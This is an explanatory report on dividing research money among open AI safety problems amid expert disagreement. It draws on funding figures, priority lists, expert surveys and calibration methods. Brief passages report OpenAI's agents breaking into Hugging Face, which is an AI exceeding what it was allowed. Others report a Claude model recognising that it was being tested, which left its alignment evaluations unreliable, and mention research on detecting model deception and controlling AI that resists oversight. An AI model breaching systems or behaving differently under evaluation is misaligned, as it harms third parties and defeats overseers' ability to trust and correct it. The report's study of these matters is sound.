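# Allocating research money across open AI problems when experts disagree about priorities

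## The funding decision, its terms and an example

Artificial intelligence has many open problems, meaning unsolved research questions that money might help answer. A large share of them concern safety, such as how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or how to keep thieves from copying the model. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund work on these problems, usually after asking experts. The funder has to divide the money even though the experts disagree about which problems should come first, and sometimes one adviser's first choice is another's last.

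### Who decides, and how much they have

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that gets most of its money from Coefficient, gives a higher figure for 2025 of over $400 million, perhaps because it defines the field more broadly. The guide also puts total donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million, and guesses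 that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

No other AI safety grantmaker is close to Coefficient in size, though the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, has the means to be. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It is hard to say how much of that will reach open problems in safety. According to Fortune (2026), the money is for life science and health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. Smaller foundations tend to run calls on a single theme. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer.

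In regranting, a donor gives budgets to individuals, often researchers, who give the money away on their own judgement. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, has run a regranting programme since 2023. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and it wants to raise $5 million for the next round (Manifund, 2026). The grants are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each on average.

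AI laboratories pay for safety research by their own staff, and some also support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits on the company's Tinker service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Public money comes partly through government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

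Very few people make the philanthropic decisions. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, written after two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell (2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, the foundation approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Grantmakers' methods are mostly informal. 80,000 Hours describes a mixture of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talk with colleagues and the record of similar grants, with explicit calculation used only for parts of the question. It warns prospective grantmakers that the experts they consult will not always agree, so they will have to decide whom to trust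 or find their own synthesis.

Staff time can be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise sit in an account for another year. Both organisations were recruiting when they published this, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. Even where the shortage is real, funders still have to choose among problems, because investigating grants on one problem leaves less time for the others. Money also remains a limit for a fund with only $10 million.

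### Giving that rises and falls with AI shares

Much of the money that funders expect next is still in company shares. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

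Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that public offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spend a tenth of that each year, giving rises by about $37 billion a year, the source of Berger's "$40-ish billion". The figure covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody knows what share AI safety will get. Coefficient is preparing for the new money by enlarging organisations now. It argues that they need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

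In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the two outside groups that OpenAI called in to analyse the breach was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan points out that if the next round of such grants comes out of AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood's grant came from an older source, mainly a Facebook fortune, but that source may be less separate from AI fortunes than it looks.

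Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to the field, are both heavily exposed to AI. Chen says so in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions drawn up for a strategy summit in October and published on 26 November with comments from about five people. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading laboratories are to lose, say, 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years, and how exposed the funders of AI safety are if that happens. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. This is weak evidence for any particular number. An 80% fall would shrink the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and other donors' wealth would probably fall at the same time.

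Another commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since funding might be worth far less in such a world because a slump would probably mean that self-improving AI, and the danger it poses, was further off. Chen agreed that this was likely but could imagine a different kind of crash, in which the government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a competitor's model. Safety funders would then lose their money while the technology kept advancing. For anyone drawing up a two-year budget, this means that a problem with many backers in December 2026 may have few a year later.

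### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and marginal value

Funders commonly judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good solving it would do, or how much harm that would prevent. Tractability is how much progress a stated sum would buy in a stated time. The sum and time need to be stated because two experts may both call a problem tractable when one is thinking of $1 million by next summer and the other of $100 million by 2035. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives.

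Some figures on neglectedness exist for AI safety as a whole. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by Chen, compared the hundreds of billions of dollars spent each year on AI with the hundreds of millions spent on safety, a ratio somewhere between 100 and 1,000 to one. These order-of-magnitude figures do not help a funder choose between safety problems, which requires knowing who already funds what. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, is a place to start, though it would not include a laboratory's spending on its own researchers, because that is not a grant.

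Work can also be neglected for good reason. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers about adverse selection, where some of the proposals they come across are still unfunded because other funders examined them and had good reasons to pass. There are no doubt also "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on.

A funder ultimately wants to know marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do, rather than the average value of the dollars already spent. One AI safety fund explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it considers how a group might use additional money as well as the cost-effectiveness of the group's existing work. Manifund relies on the same distinction in its case for regranting. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This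 could be true even if the professional is the better judge overall, because the professional will have funded the best ideas long before reaching the last $100,000. Manifund was raising money when it made this argument, and its evidence is a selection of successful grants, which is weaker than a comparison of the two groups would be.

The most important problem is therefore not always the best use of the next dollar. Smith raised with Berger the criticism that Silicon Valley's donors neglect American democracy, on which their own success depended. Berger agreed that the United States matters a great deal and said that Coefficient does spend on it. It does not spend more partly because the cause is "not as neglected" as others.

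Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving problem X would do 1,000 units of good and solving problem Y would do 100. X already has $500 million a year, and another $1 million would bring a solution 0.1% closer. Y has one small team, and the same $1 million would bring a solution 5% closer. If partial progress counts in proportion, the money does one unit of good on X (0.1% of 1,000) and five on Y (5% of 100), even though X is ten times as important.

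Neglectedness is not a separate factor in that sum because it is evidence of how much the next million will achieve. A funder who has estimated that directly should not add a bonus for neglect, which would count the same advantage twice.

### Risks, research problems and budgets

The word "priorities" can mean a ranking of risks, a ranking of research problems or a budget, and some apparent disagreements come from people answering different questions. A ranking of risks orders harms, for example by placing a takeover by AI systems above an engineered pandemic. A ranking of research problems orders the questions researchers could work on, as in a survey that asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI safety research. A budget assigns each problem a sum of money.

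None of these follows from another without further assumptions. Two experts who both consider an AI takeover the greatest risk may back quite different research, one hoping to infer a model's goals from its internal workings and the other hoping to prove in advance that the model will behave safely. Someone worried about criminals and someone worried about hostile states may disagree about the greatest risk but both support better protection against theft.

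Turning a list of research problems into a budget requires cost estimates, which such lists usually leave out. Open Philanthropy (2025), now called Coefficient, published a guide to research areas alongside a call for technical proposals. The areas range from robust unlearning (making a model permanently lose dangerous knowledge) to the theoretical study of inductive biases (the kinds of solution that training tends to favour). The guide described what the foundation wanted to fund but not how much each area would get, which depends partly on cost, because one problem may need three salaries and another a great deal of computing. For the same reason, grant sizes are a poor guide to how important a funder thinks each area is. Coefficient has approved $160 million for the alignment organisation Resolution and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, but this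 does not show that it considers alignment more than twice as important as tracking progress.

### An example fund

Take an invented fund with $20 million to spend over two years, enough for two calls the size of Astralis's. All its figures are made up, and they say nothing about the real merits of the problems. The fund has four problems to choose from:

- **A, evaluating dangerous capabilities:** testing whether a model can, for example, carry out a cyberattack or guide someone through making a pathogen.
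- **B, interpretability:** working out from a model's internal numbers what it is computing and why.
- **C, alignment methods with mathematical guarantees:** ways of building AI for which a proof shows, under stated assumptions, that the system will do what its makers intend.
- **D, security of model weights:** keeping thieves from copying the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

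Three advisers, P, Q and R, each divide 100 points of value among the problems.

| Adviser | A: evaluations | B: interpretability | C: guarantees | D: weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Q | 20 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| R | 30 | 28 | 5 | 37 |

P ranks A first, Q ranks C first and R ranks D first. The advisers disagree most about C. Q gives it more points than the other three problems together, while P and R both rank it last. All three rank B third, but R gives it more than twice as many points as Q does, a difference that a ranking alone would not show.

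The points represent value as each adviser judges it, taking importance, tractability and neglectedness together. P's 50 points for A do not by themselves mean that A should get half the money, because that depends on how fast the value of each additional dollar falls as spending on A grows. The funder trusts the three advisers equally, so its credence in each, meaning the probability it assigns to that adviser being right, is one third.

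The funder now has to check that these four problems are the right ones to list, collect the experts' judgements in a comparable form, and find out why P, Q and R differ. It then combines their ratings, turns the result into a budget, and decides whether to let several judges each control part of it. The funder may spend some of the money on tests that could settle the disagreement, and it revises both the list and the budget as results come in.

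## Drawing up the list of open problems

A new problem list can start from the research agendas that laboratories, government institutes and academics have published for years. The compilers merge these agendas, send a draft to experts and revise it until most of the experts can accept it. A funder can then remove the problems it could never pay for and add the information it needs about the rest.

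### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities in AI safety. Its first edition drew on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and on about a dozen other agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A committee of eight senior researchers produced a consultation draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The older agendas divided the field differently and used the same words in different senses, so Song and colleagues chose one set of definitions, without claiming that it was better than the others.

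The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), followed another conference in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. It has 13 topics in four areas:

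- **Risk assessment** (five topics) covers how likely and how severe harms are. The topics are tests of AI systems, the safety practices of the organisations that run them, effects on society, the risk of losing control of AI, and secure facilities for outside evaluators.
- **Development** (three topics) covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
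- **Control** (two topics) covers monitoring systems in use and intervening when they misbehave, with a separate topic for very capable systems that might resist.
- **Societal resilience** (three topics), which the 2025 edition placed under control, covers keeping track of AI systems across society, responding to incidents, and building institutions for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision.

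The same research also appears under seven policy areas, which suits an official responsible for one area, such as cybersecurity. The areas are cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models whose weights anyone can download, and loss of control. Each has a short account of what is at stake and the research the experts consider most urgent. For biological and chemical weapons, this research includes trials of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

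The report gives no ranking and no sums, so a funder cannot derive a budget from it. Bengio and colleagues call some priorities critical after the past year's events: dealing with misuse, making downloadable models safer, and evaluating and controlling AI that resists oversight. But these come from all four areas, so they rule out very little. The contributors report a high level of agreement on priorities but concede that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the research objectives.

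The two statements are compatible, because someone who would rank a problem first and someone who would rank it last can both agree that it belongs on the list. P, Q and R, the example fund's advisers, could all have signed the report. Problem A (evaluations) falls under the report's first topic, while B (interpretability) and C (mathematical guarantees) fall under development. The report is therefore much better evidence about which problems to include than about how much to spend on each.

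### What each entry needs

Bengio and colleagues open each topic with brief notes on recent developments, advantages and challenges. A funder needs to know what the problem is, whom a solution would help, what would count as progress, what the work depends on, and who already pays for it. Without this information, the experts have little basis for judging importance, tractability and neglectedness.

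Each problem statement should be narrow enough that two experts who read it think of the same work. One entry on the list that Thinking Machines Lab published with its grants is a good example. The skills a model needs to find and patch software flaws also help attackers, but the lab proposes that some skills, such as detecting intrusions, help defenders more. It asks whether further training could improve those skills while barely improving attack skills. A research team could start on that question immediately and would know if it had failed.

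Once the people drawing up the list have named whom a solution would help, they can consider what else prevents those people from being helped. Bengio and colleagues, for example, consider the science for tackling AI-made images of child sexual abuse comparatively mature. The gaps are mostly in common standards, adoption by companies and safeguards that users cannot remove. A grant to improve watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made images, may therefore help children less than paying someone to get existing watermarks adopted.

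Progress is harder to define for some problems than for others. If an entry says only "understand how models work", no result will show whether spending $5 million on it achieved anything. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2025 moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes the team's switch to problems it can try to solve directly, using experiments to measure progress. A target score on a benchmark, or standard test, is easy to write down, but Bengio and colleagues observe that benchmarks for leading models soon lose their value because people game them or models reach the top of the scale.

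Some problems depend on others. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo did not think its results could be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Such evaluations may need a way to tell whether a model has recognised the test, and interpretability might provide one. In that case, the example fund's money for A would be worth more if B succeeded.

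The fund's four entries might look like this. They are illustrations, and a real fund would need names and sums in the last column.

| Problem | Whom a solution would help | Progress within two years | Depends on | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluations | Companies and regulators deciding on a model's release | Test scores predict how much the model helps novices in a controlled trial | Access to models before release | AI companies, government institutes |
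| B: interpretability | Auditors checking a model for hidden goals | A team finds a goal that another team planted, more often than by reading the model's answers | Access to model weights | AI companies, foundations |
| C: guarantees | Operators of systems where one failure is very costly | A proof covers a working system, and outside critics accept its assumptions | A mathematical description of the system's surroundings | Foundations, public research agencies |
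| D: weight security | Anyone whom a thief could harm with the stolen model | Hired attackers with a set budget fail to copy the weights | Cooperation from AI companies | Mostly AI companies |

### Splitting and merging entries

How finely a list divides the field can change the budget even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the fund splits its $20 million equally among four entries, so each problem gets $5 million. If a specialist in evaluations drew up the list and replaced the entry for A with five (tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and automated AI research), there would be eight entries at $2.5 million each. Evaluations would get $12.5 million, and every other problem would lose half its money. Merging entries has the opposite effect. If B and C in the original list became a single entry called "alignment research", they would share one third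 of the fund instead of half.

| Money in $ million | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four entries | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A split into five | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B and C merged, then sharing equally | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Few funders would divide money so crudely, but the same thing happens if experts score each entry separately and the fund allocates money by those scores. Asking experts to divide 100 points, as the example fund does, helps only if they keep the total for each problem in mind. Q gives 20 points to A and 8 to D. If the list split A into five kinds of evaluation, Q might feel that each deserves as much as D and give A a total of 40 points instead of 20.

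If each expert names only one favourite, splitting a topic can hurt it. Suppose six out of ten experts choose evaluations and four choose guarantees, so evaluations win. If evaluations are split into five problems, those six votes may scatter so that none gets more than two, and guarantees lead with four. Someone who wanted to favour evaluations would therefore split them under equal shares and keep them whole under single votes. Specialists can also tilt the result by accident, because they see more distinctions in their own field than in other people's.

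The Singapore Consensus shows how large the effect can be on a real list. If each of its four areas gets equal money, risk assessment gets 25%. If each of its 13 topics gets equal money instead, risk assessment gets 38% and control only 15%. One of the development topics, design and implementation, has six numbered parts. If those count as separate entries, development gets the most, at 44%, and risk assessment falls to 28%. The survey of 53 experts mentioned earlier used a much finer list, with 105 research areas.

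It makes sense to split a problem when a grant could advance one part without the other, or when experts would rate the parts differently, and to merge two problems when the same projects would serve both. Tests for cyberattacks and for biological weapons need different specialists and might well deserve separate entries. The funder can limit how much these choices affect the budget by dividing the money among broad problems first, then within each. It can also repeat the calculation with a few entries split or merged. If the budget changes a great deal, it depends more on how the list is divided than on the experts' views.

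### Adding current effort

Trace, Manifund's grants database, can help identify who already funds each problem. According to *Announcing Trace*, it tracks $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, across over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. Software collects most of the records. When a funder has not published an amount, Trace's makers enter a rough estimate and label it as an estimate. Anyone can download the grant data or submit corrections.

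The $2.8 billion is mostly of historical interest to a funder, who needs to know what each problem receives now. To work that out, the funder has to pick out the grants that are still running and spread each over its term. Coefficient's $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, for example, comes to about $23 million a year. The funder also has to remove unrelated grants, since Trace contains many for animal welfare that came with the data from Coefficient and another grantmaker, EA Funds, and then assign each remaining grant to an entry on the list. Assigning grants is hardest when they give general support to an organisation that works on several problems. In that case, the best option may be to ask the organisation how its staff divide their time.

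Fellowships, in which newcomers do a research project under an experienced mentor, show where people are going rather than where money is going. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg calls the projects "more like a bet than a menu". Adding an item to a published agenda takes little effort, whereas a mentor who takes on a project has less time for others. A count of projects by theme is therefore some evidence of what the field is training its next researchers to do, which may differ from what researchers say needs doing.

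Counting projects by theme requires care because one project can have several labels. SPAR alone listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley, looks for signs of deception inside a model to stop harmful actions before the model takes them. It is labeled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If it counts as a full project under each label, the themes' shares add up to more than 100%. Counting it as a third of a project under each label avoids this.

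The choice of programmes matters more. A grid in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts more than two dozen programmes into technical research, policy and more general work, partly on "vibes" by its own account. All four programmes that Garg used are in the technical column. The policy column includes the fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes the AI governance projects that its fellows carried out from January to April 2026. A count that omits programmes like this will make governance look more neglected than it is. Weight security could also look neglected, because AI companies do much of that work in-house and don't need to advertise it to fellows. The example fund should check with the companies' security staff before treating a low count as a reason to give.

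### Signs of a bad list

Overlapping entries are a common fault and hard to avoid entirely. Song and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, which can belong to different areas depending on whether the filter counts as part of the AI system. The seven policy areas in the 2026 edition overlap much more. Monitoring of AI across society appears in all of them except the one on biological and chemical weapons. This overlap is harmless in a reference document, but a funder who gave each policy area its own budget might pay for similar monitoring tools several times, or find that each programme officer had left them to the others. One way to check for overlap is to have two people independently sort the same 20 real proposals into the entries and see how often they differ.

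A list is also hard to use if several entries have no criterion of progress. Bengio and colleagues' goals for societal resilience include improving the public's AI literacy and institutions' ability to recover from disruptions. Both are worthwhile, but almost any applicant could claim to advance them. A funder would have to choose something to measure, such as how often people fall for AI-written scams before and after an AI literacy course.

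Omissions are harder to spot, because perhaps nobody drawing up the list works on the missing problem. Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They also acknowledge that they drafted the report in English and that the contributors represent only some parts of the world. A funder who relied on the report alone would miss the kind of work that Astralis Foundation wanted to pay for, such as research on how middle powers could act as neutral parties in checking a US-China agreement. Weight security, R's first choice, is not one of the 13 topics either. The 2025 edition mentions preventing model theft only as part of building secure facilities for evaluators, a much smaller job than protecting a company's models from a hostile state.

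A funder will find some omissions by comparing its list with one that different people made for a different purpose, and by asking applicants what is missing. Thinking Machines Lab calls its list "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invites proposals on anything else in its field. This adds little work for a funder beyond reading the proposals.

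## Asking experts to rate the problems

A funder with a list of problems needs comparable judgements about each one. Elicitation means getting those judgements by a set procedure. The wording of the questions and the choice of experts can both change how the problems rank, sometimes by a lot.

### The IAPS survey

The survey of 53 experts mentioned earlier comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, describe it as the first to rank technical areas of AI safety research, where earlier work had only listed them. They listed 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written papers they picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people (10%) rated at least one area.

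Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise. They then read a short description of each area in those categories and said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
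- **Tractability:** spending about $10 million more on the area within two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

Raters could also skip an area or answer "I don't know". O'Brien and colleagues averaged each area's ratings on the two questions and multiplied the averages to get a score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. Here are the top six of the remaining 76, with some lower-scoring areas that resemble the example fund's problems. The number of raters is in brackets.

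| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluating persuasion, deception, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
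| 5 | Evaluations for cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 31 | Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| 44 | Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

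Evaluations received high ratings, and the theory of deep learning received the lowest. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much each area's raters disagreed, using the variance of their ratings, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. A variance of 0 means that everyone gave the same rating. They averaged the variances for importance and tractability.

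| Most agreement | Variance | Most disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden abilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
| Multi-agent security | 0.34 | Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 2.00 |
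| Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 0.47 | Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 1.95 |

The experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures, the closest match to the example fund's problem C (mathematical guarantees). Their ratings of its importance averaged 3.92, but varied so much that at least one of the 12 raters must have strongly disagreed that it was important while others strongly agreed. The average doesn't describe anyone's view very well, and neither would an average of P's, Q's and R's points for C.

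Interpretability (problem B) appears on both sides of the table. The raters mostly agreed about checking whether interpretability methods work, but disagreed about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to find the concepts and mechanisms inside a model. A funder who listed interpretability as one problem would have missed this difference.

### How firm the ranking is

The area in first place has only three importance ratings, all 5s. If one rater had chosen 3 instead, the average would have been 4.33 and the score 18.42, and the area would have dropped to sixth place. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities would have lowered that area's score only from 18.59 to 18.06.

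O'Brien and colleagues also publish a shortlist of the 15 most promising areas, but it misapplies their rule that an area must average at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 average below 4 on tractability: safety in interactions among many AI agents (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models (3.50). The shortlist also omits two areas that qualify. One covers transparency and communication protocols, and the other is pluralistic value alignment, which tries to make AI respect people's differing values.

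A less visible weakness is that different people rated different areas. An expert who gives many 5s raises the scores of every area in the categories they chose and none of the others. For example, every area in the multi-agent category finished in the top 30, but none had more than seven raters. They may deserve those ranks, but a few generous raters could have produced the same result. If every expert also rated the same few areas, a funder could see who was generous and adjust for it.

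The survey provides almost no information about the 29 dropped areas, so their being dropped does not mean they are low priorities. They include everything on fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, as well as evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. The ratings were nearly two years old by December 2026, a long time in this field.

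### What the wording rewards

The tractability question counts against any area that needs more than $10 million or two years. Access control (restricting who and what can reach a model's weights) has an average importance of 4.75, and only two areas rate higher, but its tractability of 2.75 puts it 44th overall. If the question had mentioned $100 million over five years and the raters had answered 4.25, access control would have scored 20.19, level with the area in third place.

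Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability are in security. O'Brien and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this work. The low score for weight security therefore matters to the example fund, whose whole budget is only twice the sum in the question, but it should matter much less to Coefficient Giving.

The word "measurable" may also raise the ratings for evaluations, because their purpose is to measure something. A better understanding of why models behave as they do could be just as valuable but harder to demonstrate after two years.

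The importance question sets a low bar for its top rating, 5. Research that would prevent accidents killing a few hundred people can earn the same rating as research that would prevent a war killing millions. The ratings also don't show how much of a problem the money would solve. Importance refers to solving the whole problem, while tractability refers only to making significant progress on it, which might mean solving 1% of it or 50%.

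### A Delphi study of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group about risks instead of research. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

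The list contained 24 risks. Experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks.

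The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

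The intervals show how much the average might change if a different group of similar experts gave the ratings. They overlap so much that the order of the first four means little. Three of the risks have the same average severity rating, 3.49 out of 5.

Through all three rounds, the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, centralisation of power, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's. They also had no common top concern. When each expert could name up to three from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a test of their views, might settle some of the remaining disagreement.

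A funder cannot use these results to choose research, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was, and they list this as a limitation. The drop in estimates between the two scenarios, such as the fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, is a poor measure of tractability. High estimates have further to fall, and the study described the measures so briefly that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

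Ratings also depend on how harm is defined. The Delphi study puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, while O'Brien and colleagues' definition of severe harm implies $100 million per death. Relative to deadly risks, mainly financial risks therefore reach the top level much more easily in the Delphi study than they would at O'Brien and colleagues' ratio.

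### Testing the experts with Cooke's method

In both surveys, each rating of an item counts equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Researchers have used it for questions such as volcanic hazards and how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how it works:

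1. The analyst prepares seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think that the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the low value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the high one.
3. The three values mark out four ranges. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
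4. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is the one that gives the combined answers the best score on the seed questions.
6. The analyst combines the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

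The calibration score comes from the statistic T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p). N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a range, p is the share expected to fall there, and the sum runs over the four ranges. T is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as the differences between them increase. The analyst converts T into a probability using a chi-squared distribution.

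Suppose the example fund's advisers each answer 20 seed questions. The results and information scores are invented, and no cut-off applies.

| Adviser | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Q | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.8 | 1% |
| R | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 44% |

Eight true answers fell outside the range between Q's low and high values, while a well-calibrated expert would expect two. Q would therefore get almost no weight, despite giving the narrowest ranges. The fund has not actually tested its advisers, so its credence in each stays at one third.

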